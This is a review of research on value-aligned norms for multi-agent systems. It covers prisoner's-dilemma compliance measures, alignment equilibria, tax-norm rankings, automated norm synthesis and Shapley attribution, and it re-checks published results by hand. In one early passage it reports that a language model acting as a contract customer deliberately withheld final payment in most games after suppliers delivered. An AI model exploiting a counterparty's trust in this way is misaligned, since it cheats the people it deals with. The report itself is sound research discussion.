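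Researchers who describe a strategy's character often already divide how many times a behaviour occurs by the number of occasions for it. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) defines a player's forgivingness as the number of times it cooperates immediately after an opponent's defection, divided by the number of defections it suffers. In the long run, forgivingness is 1 for mostly cooperate and 0 for both tit-for-tat and mostly defect, so it doesn't distinguish the last two, which differ in how they respond to cooperation. The same paper uses a rating called Eigenmoses, which is higher for players that cooperate with cooperative opponents and defect against defecting ones. An agent can therefore lower its rating by cooperating with a defecting opponent, which no norm against defection would count as a violation.

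A third possible denominator is the number of games. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) had language models act as customers and suppliers under a contract. As a customer facing cooperative suppliers, GPT-5.6 Sol complied on 83% of turns but defected unilaterally in 90% of games. It typically waited until the supplier had delivered all the goods and then withheld the final payment. It also earned the most of the models tested. Judged by its per-turn rate alone, the model would seem a little careless rather than untrustworthy with a final payment. Violation rates also don't separate deliberate defections from other defections. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classed 93.6% of customers' defections as deliberate, compared with 55.6% of suppliers'.

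*NormGym* (2026) goes further and counts a test episode as a joint success only if the agent completes its task without a single violation. This standard is demanding in long games. An agent with an independent 1% chance of breaking a norm in each round completes a hundred rounds without a violation only 37% of the time. The standard can also hide large differences between strategies. Against the coin-flipping Beta, the chance of playing ten rounds without defecting is 1/2 for mostly cooperate but 1 in 1,024 for both tit-for-tat and mostly defect, because each of those two needs a cooperative opening move and then nine cooperative moves in a row from Beta. Yet over the ten rounds, tit-for-tat defects half the time on average and mostly defect nine times in ten.

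Mistakes create a further gap between compliance and results. If both agents play tit-for-tat and one defects by accident, the other copies the defection in the next round, the first copies it in the round after that, and they continue to take turns defecting. Baek and colleagues call this a long and costly vendetta. Only the accident breaks the norm against defecting on a partner who has just cooperated, because every later defection responds to one by the partner. After the accident, both agents comply with the norm in every round but earn 4.5 a round instead of 6.

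In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) argue that compliance rates are necessary but not sufficient, because they do not show why agents comply or whether the norms fit the agents' values. They call for indices that measure how far an agent's actions satisfy both its values and the norms, but do not yet offer formulas. Until formulas exist, a table with separate columns for violations and for each value is a reasonable substitute.

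### Equilibrium by value instead of payoff

An agent that cares about a value may change its strategy to serve that value better. Montes and Sierra therefore adapt the Nash equilibrium. Write A(s, t) for Alpha's value alignment score when Alpha plays strategy s and Beta plays t, and B(s, t) for Beta's score. The pair (s, t) is an alignment equilibrium if

A(s, t) ≥ A(s′, t) for every other strategy s′ that Alpha could use, and

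B(s, t) ≥ B(s, t′) for every other strategy t′ that Beta could use.

The two scores may measure different values. If the game lasts one round and the scores are simply the payoffs, the definition reduces to the ordinary Nash equilibrium. (The "value-norm equilibrium" of Ajmeri and colleagues is a different idea. It describes a whole system in which the members' values and the norms agree.)

Montes and Sierra do not establish when an alignment equilibrium exists, but in many cases its existence follows from Nash's theorem. We can treat each complete strategy as a single action and its alignment score as the payoff. If each agent chooses from a finite list of strategies and may pick among them at random before play starts, this is an ordinary finite game, so it has at least one equilibrium. If agents cannot choose at random, there may be no equilibrium.

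They adapt Pareto optimality in the same way. A pair of strategies has Pareto optimal alignment if no other pair raises one agent's score without lowering the other's. Mutual defection is not Pareto optimal by payoffs, but if both agents score outcomes by equality, constant mutual defection gets the maximum score of 1 and so has Pareto optimal alignment.

A designer still has to choose among such criteria. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that, even with ordinary payoffs, equilibrium, total welfare, Pareto optimality and concern for the worst-off player select different outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma. Only the security criterion, under which each player maximizes the payoff it can guarantee itself, selects the same outcome as equilibrium.

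### The 2020 experiment

Montes and Sierra looked for alignment equilibria in games of ten rounds, estimating each score from 10,000 sampled paths. They used Gini equality and the companion score for personal gain. They could not feasibly search every possible strategy, so they searched two small families of them.

In the first family, each agent cooperates with its own fixed probability. When both agents value equality, Montes and Sierra report an equilibrium wherever the two probabilities are equal. These equilibria include the two Pareto optimal cases, in which both agents always cooperate or both always defect. When both value personal gain, the only equilibrium is for both to always defect. The same holds when one values gain and the other equality, because the first defects whatever the other does and the second can match it only by defecting too. Neither of these last two equilibria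 is Pareto optimal, because if both agents always cooperated, an agent that values gain would do better and one that values equality would keep its score of 1.

In the second family, Alpha has one of the three named strategies and Beta has a fixed probability of cooperating. Montes and Sierra report that the outcome depends on what Alpha values, not on what Beta values. If Alpha values equality, it plays tit-for-tat or mostly cooperate, Beta always cooperates, and the outcome is Pareto optimal. If Alpha values gain, it plays tit-for-tat or mostly defect, Beta never cooperates, and the outcome is not Pareto optimal. They conclude that the agent with the more deliberate strategy determines the outcome, and that giving Alpha such strategies moves the equality equilibrium towards cooperation.

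### Why tit-for-tat keeps equality stable

In the second family, Alpha's equality score under tit-for-tat hardly changes with Beta's probability of cooperating, whereas under the other two strategies it changes a great deal. The payoff table explains this. In any round, Alpha's payoff minus Beta's is 9 if only Beta cooperates, −9 if only Alpha does, and 0 otherwise. Over a whole game, Alpha's lead is therefore

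9 × (Beta's cooperative moves − Alpha's cooperative moves)

Under tit-for-tat, Alpha's moves are Beta's moves one round late. All of them cancel except Alpha's first move and Beta's last:

Alpha's lead = 9 × (Beta's last move − Alpha's first move)

where cooperation counts as 1 and defection as 0. The gap is never more than 9 points, however long the game lasts and however Beta plays.

Alpha's first move is a fair coin flip, so after any round the two agents have equal points half the time and are 9 points apart the other half. Beta's probability of cooperating affects only their combined points, and therefore how much a 9-point gap matters. Averaged over ten rounds, the equality score is 0.65 if Beta never cooperates, 0.74 if it always does, and in between for any other probability. Mostly cooperate scores 0 against a Beta that never cooperates, because half the time Alpha opens with cooperation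 and lets Beta exploit it in every round. Mostly defect scores 0 against a Beta that always cooperates, because half the time Alpha opens with defection and exploits Beta in every round.

Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2013), in *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?*, prove more generally that tit-for-tat is essentially unbeatable in every symmetric game with two players and two actions. This means that no opponent's total payoff over all rounds can exceed tit-for-tat's by more than the largest payoff difference possible in one round. Their informal argument is that an opponent can gain on a tit-for-tat player only by defecting while that player cooperates. To do so again, the opponent must first cooperate while the tit-for-tat player defects, which gives back the advantage.

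An unbeatable strategy can still be unfair. Duersch and colleagues note that constant defection and grim trigger are also essentially unbeatable. Both can finish far ahead of their opponents, whereas tit-for-tat always finishes close to its opponent's score.

The result also depends on there being only two actions. With more, tit-for-tat is essentially unbeatable only if each action can be assigned a number so that the difference between the players' payoffs in a round always equals the number for one player's action minus the number for the other's. The optional dilemma, in which either agent may decline to play, fails this condition, and Beta can exploit it by cooperating, defecting and declining in turn. Alpha, copying one round late, cooperates whenever Beta defects, which puts Beta 9 points further ahead. In the other two rounds one of them declines, so both get the same payoff. Beta's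 lead therefore grows by 9 points every three rounds, without limit. If the payoff for declining is above 4.5, Beta also scores more this way than it would from steady cooperation. Tit-for-tat may therefore no longer protect equality when a designer adds a right to refuse.

### Checking the published equilibria

Montes and Sierra's November 2020 preprint and the version Springer published in 2021 list the same equilibria. The checks below are in neither version, but anyone with the payoff table can repeat them. They apply the definition of an equilibrium within the same two families of strategies, testing whether either agent could raise its own score by changing strategy alone. A path's score lies between −1 and 1, so the standard error over 10,000 paths is at most 0.01, which is too small to plausibly explain a failed check.

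Take first the pair of tit-for-tat and constant defection, which the paper lists as an equilibrium whenever Alpha values gain. Suppose Beta values gain as well. Each time Beta cooperates, it loses 3 points at once and gets 6 back in the next round, when Alpha copies it. Only a cooperative move in round ten brings nothing back. Over ten rounds, Beta's expected total is

33 + 24q

The 33 consists of 30 points for defecting throughout and 3 for the even chance that Alpha opens with cooperation. Beta earns 3.3 a round and scores −0.27 if it never cooperates, but earns 5.7 a round and scores 0.27 if it always does. Beta would therefore switch, so the pair is not an equilibrium. Nor is it an equilibrium if Beta values equality, since Beta can then raise its score from 0.65 to 0.74 by always cooperating.

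Other research on tit-for-tat supports this. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* shows that against a player who reacts only to its opponent's last move, the opponent always has a best reply that depends only on its own last move and involves no chance. So against tit-for-tat, Beta needs to consider only constant cooperation, constant defection and alternating between the two, which in the long run earn 6, 3 and 4.5 a round, respectively. In *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games*, McAvoy, Sehwag and colleagues (2025) simulated an agent that gradually learns to earn more in a version of the dilemma with slightly different payoffs. Against a fixed tit-for-tat player, it quickly learned to cooperate. They explain that because tit-for-tat gives both players equal long-run payoffs, a selfish opponent can improve its own payoff only by improving both.

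Montes and Sierra correctly find that mostly defect and constant defection form an equilibrium. They then add tit-for-tat to the list because it leads to the same moves as mostly defect against a partner who never cooperates. This is a mistake because Beta's best choice depends on how Alpha would respond if Beta changed strategy. Tit-for-tat and mostly defect respond differently to such a change, so they can give Beta opposite incentives.

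Mostly cooperate with constant cooperation fails to be an equilibrium for a similar reason when Alpha values equality and Beta values gain. Against a Beta that always cooperates, mostly cooperate leads to the same moves as tit-for-tat. But after Alpha first cooperates, Beta can defect as often as it likes without losing Alpha's cooperation. Beta needs to cooperate occasionally only because Alpha may open with a defection and then keep defecting until Beta cooperates once. Beta scores 0.27 if it always cooperates and 0.57 if it cooperates a fifth of the time. Its best probability of cooperating, a little under 0.3, gives 0.58. The paper describes a peak in Beta's gain at low rates of cooperation against this strategy, which contradicts its table of equilibria.

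The paper also misses some equilibria. Mostly defect with constant defection passes the test when both agents value equality. Their score is 0.65. Alpha cannot improve on it, because against this Beta tit-for-tat does equally well and mostly cooperate scores 0. Any cooperation by Beta would on average widen the gap. The same pair passes when Alpha values equality and Beta values gain. This table gives the full results for the second family:

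| Alpha's value | Beta's value | Published equilibria | Equilibria that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | Equality | tit-for-tat or mostly cooperate, with constant cooperation | both of these, and mostly defect with constant defection |
| Gain | Gain | tit-for-tat or mostly defect, with constant defection | mostly defect only |
| Gain | Equality | tit-for-tat or mostly defect, with constant defection | mostly defect only |
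| Equality | Gain | tit-for-tat or mostly cooperate, with constant cooperation | tit-for-tat only, and mostly defect with constant defection |

Mostly defect with constant defection is thus an equilibrium whichever values the two agents hold.

### Equal chances of cooperating

The claim about the first family, that any two equal probabilities form an equilibrium for equality, also fails. Suppose both agents cooperate with probability 0.9. Their payoffs in a round differ if exactly one of them defects, and the probability of this is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. If Alpha switches to always cooperating, the payoffs differ only when Beta defects, with probability 0.1. The switch makes equal payoffs more likely even though the agents' strategies now differ, so the original pair is not an equilibrium.

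In a single round, an agent that values equality should always cooperate if the other agent's probability of cooperating is above 1/2 and never cooperate if it is below. Only the moves determine who is ahead, and agents with the same probability of cooperating can still make different moves. The equilibria for one round are therefore that both agents always cooperate, both always defect, or both cooperate with probability 1/2.

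The published claim is a good approximation for very long games, but not for games of ten rounds. When both probabilities are 0.9, the equality score over ten rounds is 0.78, and it rises to 0.83 if one agent always cooperates. In a much longer game, two agents with equal probabilities have roughly equal numbers of lone defections, because the difference between their counts grows with the square root of the number of rounds while the total grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The score therefore approaches 1. With unequal probabilities, the difference grows in proportion to the total, so the score does not approach 1.

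### Which conclusions survive

The paper's main conclusion, that some equality equilibria are Pareto optimal and the gain equilibria are not, holds in both families. In the second, tit-for-tat paired with constant cooperation is a Pareto-optimal equality equilibrium and has the highest possible equality score, 0.74. The only gain equilibrium there gives Alpha −0.37 and Beta −0.27, but they would score 0.37 and 0.27 if Alpha played tit-for-tat and Beta always cooperated.

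The conclusion that Alpha's value determines the outcome is only partly correct. If Alpha values gain, both agents defect regardless of what Beta values. If Alpha values equality, there is a cooperative equilibrium and a defecting one, and Alpha's value does not determine which one the agents reach.

Alpha's strategies by themselves do not move equality towards cooperation either. The cooperative equilibrium scores higher on equality than the defecting one only because Alpha's first move is random. Half the time, that move creates a gap of 9 points, which matters less if the agents then earn a combined 12 points a round instead of 6. If both agents cooperated from the start, or both defected from the start, they would score 1.

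All of these results also depend on Beta being unable to react to Alpha's moves. Montes and Sierra acknowledge that they restrict the search, but the definition of an alignment equilibrium covers every strategy an agent could use, and a Beta that can react has better options. Against mostly defect, a gain-seeking Beta could cooperate in round one, continue through round nine if Alpha cooperated too, and then defect in round ten. If Alpha opened with a defection, Beta would defect from round two. Beta's expected total would be 45, compared with 33 from constant defection.

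If Alpha plays tit-for-tat, a Beta that values equality could also improve on constant cooperation by defecting from round two onwards whenever Alpha opens with a defection. Beta's first defection would bring both agents to 9 points, and they would stay level because Alpha would then copy Beta's defections. The equality score would rise from 0.74 to 0.90, but in half of all games the agents would stop cooperating for the rest of the game. None of the pairs in the last column of the table remains an equilibrium if Beta may use any strategy.

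The simplest equilibria in the first family do pass this wider test. An agent who values gain can do no better against a constant defector than to defect. Two agents who always cooperate, or who always defect, have the highest possible equality score. These cases are enough to support the paper's main conclusion for games of known length. If the game has an uncertain end and is likely enough to continue, the unforgiving strategy that Nash described makes constant cooperation a Pareto optimal equilibrium for gain as well.

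Constant mutual defection is the hardest problem to detect with only one or two of these measures. It is an alignment equilibrium whichever of the two values each agent holds. It also never breaks the norm against defecting on a partner who has just cooperated, because neither agent ever cooperates. A designer who set only that norm and cared only about equality would find nothing wrong.

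## Choosing among norms by the values they promote

In the search for equilibria, the norms stayed fixed and the agents chose among strategies. A designer can also turn the problem round by assuming how the agents will behave and looking for the norm that best serves a value. Sierra and colleagues did this for the repeated dilemma with three tax norms. The first takes nothing. The second is a rising tax, which takes nothing from a payoff of 0 or 3, 3 points from a payoff of 6 and 5 points from a payoff of 9. The third takes a flat one third of every payoff. Nobody receives the tax, so the agents are left with these payoffs:

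| | Both cooperate | One defects (defector, cooperator) | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 6, 6 | 9, 0 | 3, 3 |
| Rising tax | 3, 3 | 4, 0 | 3, 3 |
| Flat tax | 4, 4 | 6, 0 | 2, 2 |

Sierra and colleagues scored the norms from Alpha's point of view with their four formulas for equality, using 20,000 sampled paths of ten rounds. They did not model strategies. In four of their five settings, one agent always cooperates or always defects while the other acts at random, and in the fifth, both act at random.

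They conclude that the rising tax suits strong supporters of equality, meaning agents who use gap reduction. For moderate supporters, who use equal growth or relative growth, they find that no norm stands out unless Beta always defects, in which case the rising tax ranks first. They report that the norms tie under every formula when both agents act at random, because random play already leads to an egalitarian society.

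A ranking doesn't show how much the norms differ. Suppose Alpha always cooperates and Beta defects in five of the ten rounds. Without a tax they end with 30 and 75 points, a relative gap of 0.60. Under the rising tax they end with 15 and 35, a gap of 0.571. Gap reduction divides the final gap by the number of rounds, so the scores are −0.060 and −0.057. The difference of 0.003 is much larger than the sampling error, which is about 0.0001 with 20,000 paths. But the tax barely narrows the gap, and it takes 55 of the agents' 105 points.

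### Checking the ranking

The flat tax scales every payoff by the same factor, which does not change the result of any of the four formulas, so it must tie with no tax in every setting. Yet Sierra and colleagues rank it below no tax for own growth in three of the five settings: when Alpha always cooperates, when Alpha always defects, and when Beta always defects.

Own growth cannot distinguish between the three norms when agents act at random. Alpha's own growth in round t is the share of its accumulated points that it earned in that round. If every round is an independent random draw, each of the t rounds has the same expected share. The shares add to 1, so the expected share is 1/t, whatever the payoffs are. The only exception is when Alpha has earned nothing so far, which is equally likely under all three norms. Relative growth is half the difference between the two agents' own growth,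 so it can't distinguish between the norms either.

They do differ on gap reduction and equal growth, and the rising tax always does better on both. Without a tax, each agent earns 6/9 of a lone defector's gain under mutual cooperation and 3/9 under mutual defection. Under the rising tax, each earns 3/4 of that gain in both cases. Rounds with equal payoffs therefore make up a larger share of the agents' wealth under the rising tax, so the relative gap is smaller on every path that has a gap and at least one such round.

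| Formula | Published ranking | Ranking by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Gap reduction | rising tax first, but a three-way tie if both agents act at random | rising tax first |
| Equal growth | three-way tie, but rising tax first if Beta always defects | rising tax first |
| Relative growth | three-way tie, but rising tax first if Beta always defects | three-way tie |
| Own growth | no tax, flat tax, rising tax if Alpha always cooperates; flat tax last if either agent always defects; otherwise a tie | three-way tie |

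Even if Sierra and colleagues ignored small differences, that would not explain the mismatches. When both agents act at random, gap reduction gives about −0.028 without a tax and −0.023 under the rising tax, a larger difference than the 0.003 in the worked case. When Alpha always defects and Beta acts at random, equal growth gives about 0.11 without a tax and 0.14 under the rising tax, which Sierra and colleagues list as a tie. Random play also does not produce an egalitarian society in ten rounds, since the average relative gap at the end is still 0.28 without a tax.

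### What random play hides

The main conclusion, that the rising tax is best for reducing the gap, holds after these checks, but it assumes that the agents ignore the tax. Under the rising tax, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both give each agent 3, so the agents no longer gain anything by cooperating with each other. A lone defector gets 4, and defection still dominates. Mutual defection is now also Pareto optimal, because no outcome gives either agent more without giving the other less.

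Under the rising tax, repeating the game cannot sustain cooperation between two self-interested agents either, however likely another round is. An agent that defects gains 1 point at once and then loses nothing when the other agent stops cooperating. Without a tax, the agents can sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least 1/2, and the flat tax does not change that threshold.

Agents who respond to their incentives would therefore defect in every round, and their holdings would be equal with or without the tax, even though the tax is the norm that scores best for equality. The tax would also remove any chance of earning 6 a round. The designer can avoid this by leaving the payoff of 6 alone and taking 4 from the payoff of 9. A lone defector then keeps 5, and mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. Sierra and colleagues say that strategies were not the focus of their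 paper, and they list the assumption that all transitions are equally likely as a topic for future study.

### Searching for norms automatically

Sierra and colleagues also left open how to find the best set of norms. Comparing three taxes by hand is easy, but a tax code with a dozen adjustable rates has far too many versions to list. In *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, Montes and Sierra (2021) used a computer to search for the rates that give the highest score, and they extended the method in 2022. Both versions fix the norms before the system starts running, while other methods revise them as the agents interact. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) surveys such methods, including *IRON*, which generates norms that avoid conflicts without over-regulating the agents.

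Montes and Sierra's example is a society of 200 agents, each starting with a random wealth between 0 and 100. At every step the program sorts them by wealth into five groups of 40. Four norms then apply:

- Collection sets a tax rate for each group.
- Redistribution sets each group's share of the common fund, which grows by 5% before the agents get it back. Members of a group split its share equally.
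- Detection sets the chance of catching a tax evader, up to a maximum of 50%.
- The fine sets what a caught evader pays on top of the tax. Nobody can pay more than they own.

Ten agents always try to evade the tax and the other 190 always pay. The four norms have twelve numerical parameters in total. Montes and Sierra score society after ten steps on two values, equality and fairness. Equality is 1 minus twice the Gini index. Fairness means that evaders should end up poor, so its score is twice the share of evaders who are in the poorest group, minus 1.

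The search uses a genetic algorithm that keeps 100 candidate sets of norms and estimates each one's score from 500 simulated paths. It draws candidates in pairs, keeps the better of each pair as a parent, and blends the numbers of two parents to make a new candidate. The five best candidates pass unchanged into the next generation. This method suits the problem because it needs only the scores, not a formula for how they change with each tax rate.

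The 2021 searches were for equality and for fairness separately. In 2022 Montes and Sierra added two more, one for the product of the two scores and one that maximises whichever of the two is lower. All figures here are percentages, with the poorest group first:

| Search target | Tax rates | Shares of the fund | Detection | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27 | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13 | 44 | 61 |
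| Fairness | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66 | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9 | 45 | 56 |
| Product | 2, 79, 56, 65, 59 | 2, 28, 25, 35, 10 | 31 | 77 |
| Lower score | 4, 60, 74, 33, 58 | 3, 37, 35, 16, 9 | 45 | 85 |

The equality norms score 0.95 for equality, and the fairness norms score 0.93 for fairness. The best product of the two scores is 0.66. Montes and Sierra call these norms optimal, but the algorithm stops once a candidate scores above 0.9, so the equality and fairness norms are only the first it found above that threshold.

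Norms written by hand can do better on fairness, if the fine is a share of the evader's wealth. Such norms could tax nobody, catch evaders half the time, take everything they own, and divide the proceeds among the four richer groups. An evader has a 1 in 1,024 chance of escaping for all ten steps, and one who has lost everything stays in the poorest group. The fairness score would be above 0.99, and no honest agent would pay anything. A high fairness score therefore doesn't require the heavy taxes that the fairness norms place on the richer groups.

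### How much each norm contributes

A designer may want to know which of the four norms produces the result. Removing one norm at a time can mislead, because one norm's effect can depend on another. In the prisoner's dilemma, a fine of 7 for defecting and a one-in-two chance of detection have no effect separately, but together they raise each agent's payoff from 3 to 6 a round. Removing either one loses the whole gain of 3, so each would seem to be responsible for all of it.

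The Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members, avoids counting the gain twice. The method adds norms one at a time to a baseline with none and records how much each addition changes the score. A norm's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. In the dilemma, the first norm added contributes 0 and the second contributes 3, regardless of which comes first, so each has a Shapley value of 1.5.

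In general, for a system N of n norms, the Shapley value of norm i is

φᵢ = Σ [ k! (n − k − 1)! / n! ] × [ score(M with i) − score(M) ]

where the sum runs over every set M of the other norms, and k is the number of norms in M. The Shapley values always add up to the score of the whole system minus the score of the baseline. The baseline in the taxed society has no tax, no detection and no fine, and an equal share of the fund for each group, so nobody's wealth changes.

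| Norm | Equality | Fairness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Redistribution | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Detection | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Fine | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Sum | 0.61 | 1.52 | 0.83 |
| Score minus baseline | 0.61 | 1.52 | 0.88 |

Each column gives the Shapley values of the norms chosen for that target. The first two columns add up correctly. Montes and Sierra report a sum of 0.88 for the third, but their published values add up to 0.83, so at least one figure must be wrong.

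They infer from the first column that wealth becomes more equal when the agents pay the tax, before any money comes back. This can't be right, because the equality norms tax every group at a fairly similar rate, and taxing everyone at the same rate leaves the Gini index unchanged, just as the flat tax left Sierra and colleagues' formulas unchanged. The relative differences narrow because everyone gets a similar amount back. If everyone paid a flat 27% and received an equal share of the enlarged fund, the Gini index would be multiplied by 0.72 at every step, falling from 0.33 to about 0.01 after ten steps.

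The misreading comes from the baseline, whose redistribution norm already divides the fund equally among the groups. Adding collection therefore introduces both the tax and an equal payout. The 0.03 for redistribution measures only the effect of moving from equal shares to the slightly unequal ones the search found. Because a Shapley value depends on what the designer counts as the absence of a norm, the designer should report the baseline with it.

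A Shapley value of 0 could mean that a norm never makes a difference, or that it helps in some combinations and does equal harm in others. Montes and Sierra prove that if adding a norm never lowers the score, a value of 0 can only mean that the norm never makes a difference. They checked every combination and found that this condition holds for the equality norms, but not for the other two systems. The 0.00 for collection in the third column therefore does not show that the tax rates are irrelevant to the product.

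### Serving several values at once

Norms that promote one value well can do little for another. Montes and Sierra call two values compatible to degree d under a set of norms if both score at least d, so the degree of compatibility is the lower of the two scores. The last two columns below show the quantities the scores are based on.

| Norms chosen for | Equality score | Fairness score | Gini index | Evaders in the poorest group |
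|---|---|---|---|---|
| No norms | 0.34 | −0.59 | 0.33 | 21% |
| Equality | 0.95 | −0.28 | 0.03 | 36% |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 97% |
| Product | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.15 | 94% |
| Lower score | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 87% |

The compatibility between equality and fairness is −0.28 under the equality norms and 0.60 under the fairness norms. The fairness norms also make wealth more equal, but the equality norms leave most evaders outside the poorest group. Whether the two values are compatible therefore depends on which norms are in force.

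The search for the highest compatibility reached 0.74, compared with 0.71 under the product norms, which Montes and Sierra concede is not much of an improvement. Equality rises by 0.03, but fairness falls by 0.14. A measure that depends only on the lower score does not reflect how well the norms do on the other value, so a designer should look at both scores before choosing.

Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023), in *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System*, use algorithms that treat each value as a separate objective throughout the search. The algorithms return a Pareto front, a set of solutions in which no value can score higher unless another scores lower. They tested four of these algorithms on the taxed society. NSGA-II had the best average results with two values and MOEA/DD with five, while MOMBI2 did very badly with two values but well with five. A designer can't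 assume that an algorithm suited to one set of values will work for a larger one.

With five values, the government values equality and the middle group values fairness. The richest group wants the largest possible share of all wealth, the second richest wants the largest gain from the fund, and the poorest wants a low tax rate. The remaining group has no value of its own. The agents vote to choose one solution from the front. Each picks one of the adjustable numbers at random, such as the fine or its own group's share of the fund, and votes for the solution in which that number is highest. They therefore vote on the norms rather than the values the norms were meant to serve. In the winning solution, the poorest group, which values only a low tax rate, pays the highest rate, 71%.

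For two values, Riad and colleagues report a solution that scores 0.80 for fairness and 0.86 for equality, and say that this improves on Montes and Sierra's results. Both scores are above 0.74, but the solution catches evaders 92% of the time, although the model sets a maximum of 50%, and its five shares of the fund add up to 276% instead of 100%. They also draw the number of evaders at random instead of fixing it at ten. The comparison therefore doesn't show that their method finds better norms for the same society. The case for a Pareto front doesn't depend on this comparison, though. A designer who sees the whole front can tell how much equality they would give up for a little more fairness, which a single weighted total doesn't show.

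### Selecting norms from a list

Sometimes the designer already has a list of possible norms and has to decide which to adopt. Serramia and colleagues treat this as a yes-or-no choice for each norm. They score each norm by how far it promotes each value, weighted by the value's importance. A standard optimisation program then picks the set with the highest total score, leaving out combinations that conflict and norms that a broader norm makes redundant.

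In the example with rubbish in the agents' path, an obligation to clean up rubbish that blocks the way scores 0.3. An obligation to clean up all visible rubbish scores 0 because the time it takes cancels out the gain in civility. A permission to kick rubbish aside scores −1. No two of these norms are compatible, so the program chooses the first.

Serramia and colleagues also applied the method to survey answers on adoption by homosexual couples and on divorce, weighting religious and non-religious respondents by their numbers. It selects norms that permit both in Sweden and the Czech Republic and norms that prohibit both in Albania. The Czech result for adoption is close, with permission scoring 0.07. Non-religious respondents there rate adoption at 0.12 and religious ones at −0.09, so the result would change if the religious share rose from 22% to above 57%. These scores measure respondents'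 opinions. Whether a majority's opinion should decide who may adopt a child is a separate question.

Adding up scores can favour a set of norms just because it contains more of them, a problem that Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020) had already pointed out in an earlier method in *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems*. Suppose the authorities at an airport border value free movement above safety. A norm that lets everyone cross freely gets 2 points, and each norm that supports safety gets 1. Requiring a passport, a security check and a customs form then scores 3 and wins, although the authorities said that free movement mattered more. Similarly, if a designer in the prisoner's dilemma split "do not defect" into one norm for odd rounds and another for even rounds, the score could double even though the agents' duties would be the same.

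The method gives a norm that serves the preferred value more weight than all the lower-ranked norms together. Free crossing gets 7 points and each of the six safety norms gets 1, so free crossing outweighs them even if the authorities could adopt all six. This follows the ranking strictly, perhaps too strictly, because one minor norm for free movement would outweigh any number of important safety measures. The authorities only have to rank the values and list which norms promote each one, so they don't have to invent numbers.

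Someone still has to write the norms to choose from. *Grounded Normative Rule Generation with Structured Search* (2026) includes a prompt for using a language model to turn a management goal into a norm for a society of agents. The model has to state what triggers the norm, what it requires or forbids, how to enforce it and how an agent can appeal. The prompt also lists the actions and kinds of evidence available in that society, so the norm can refer to things the system can observe.

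### When the score rises but the value does not

All these methods maximise a formula that stands in for a value, and a norm can raise the score without serving the value. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a norm that obliges both agents to defect gets the highest possible score for Gini equality, the same as one that obliges them to cooperate. In the same game, a 100% tax gets the highest possible score for gap reduction, because it leaves both agents equal with nothing. A search program that only maximises the score could select either norm, though no designer would adopt them.

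In the taxed society, the fairness formula counts how many evaders end up poor. The norms that score best do so largely by keeping the poorest group poor. That group pays almost no tax and receives 2% of the fund, so an evader who falls into it can't recover. But the group has 40 members and there are only ten evaders, so at least 30 honest members can't recover either, and this doesn't lower the fairness score.

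The same norms give some agents a short-term reason to evade. An honest agent in one of the two richest groups loses 72% or 66% of its wealth in tax at each step. An evader in the same group has a 45% chance of being caught and can lose at most all its wealth, so it loses at most 45% on average. Over several steps this advantage disappears, because an evader will probably be caught and then remain among the poorest. The agents in the model don't weigh these outcomes, because each one either always evades or always pays. Montes and Sierra expect that the best norms would change if agents could decide whether to comply.

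The equality formula has a similar gap. Under the equality norms, some evaders end up well above the average honest agent. Montes and Sierra say that this "clearly goes against our sense" of what a fair tax code should do, although neither formula measures it directly. Under the norms with the highest compatibility, the run they plot ends with the population split into two separate classes, one on each side of 50 units of wealth, which many people would not call equality. The most extreme case comes from an earlier version of the paper by Riad and colleagues. When they picked the norms that most favour the richest group, it ended up with 99.9% of all wealth, and the fairness score was still close to the highest they had found. (They report fairness scores of up to 7 in that version, although the formula they give cannot exceed 1.)

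Montes and Sierra accept that their formulas are only proxies. Their main answer is that the designer is responsible for saying what a value means in a given setting. They also intend the Shapley values and compatibility scores to help. A designer who finds either unacceptable can change the norms or formulas and run the search again.

This is a reasonable division of labour, but both tools calculate their results from the formulas that the search maximised. If a formula leaves out the honest poor, so do the Shapley values and compatibility scores based on it. Montes and Sierra noticed the rich evaders in a plot of everyone's wealth. A designer could look for such problems more systematically by choosing some measures in advance, keeping them out of the search, and checking the result against them. For the fairness norms, one measure could be the share of honest agents who end up poorer than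 they began.

The formulas could also depend less on the designer. Montes and Sierra suggest combining their search with a method that automatically works out what a value means in a particular setting. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) and *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) address the related problem of learning a society's values from its members' preferences. A learned formula is still a proxy, though. People may never have compared outcomes like the ones a search produces, such as a society in which evaders are poor because everyone near them is poor too.

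A designer can also make some requirements mandatory instead of including them in the score. *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* distinguishes conditions that a solution must meet from objectives that it should pursue as far as possible. In the taxed society, the designer could require that the poorest group receive at least a fifth of the fund, and search for the fairest norms among those that meet this condition. This would rule out the fairness norms in the table, however well they scored. But the designer has to think of the condition, and may do so only after seeing which norms the search finds without it.

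## Testing whether compliance lasts when agents may refuse

If the agents in the taxed society could change their minds, some of the honest ones might stop paying once they saw evaders doing well. To test whether compliance would last, a designer has to make an assumption about how agents change their behavior. Some might ignore a norm for reasons the designer can't model. Others might work out their best action, copy whoever earns the most, or act on a signal such as a traffic light. Whether a norm lasts can depend on which of these the designer assumes.

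### When some agents ignore the norm

In the compliance game that Ågotnes and colleagues described in 2007, a designer wants universal compliance to be a Nash equilibrium. It is not one in their example of two agents who want the same resource, because either agent does better by breaking the norm alone. Deciding whether a suitable normative system exists is NP-complete.

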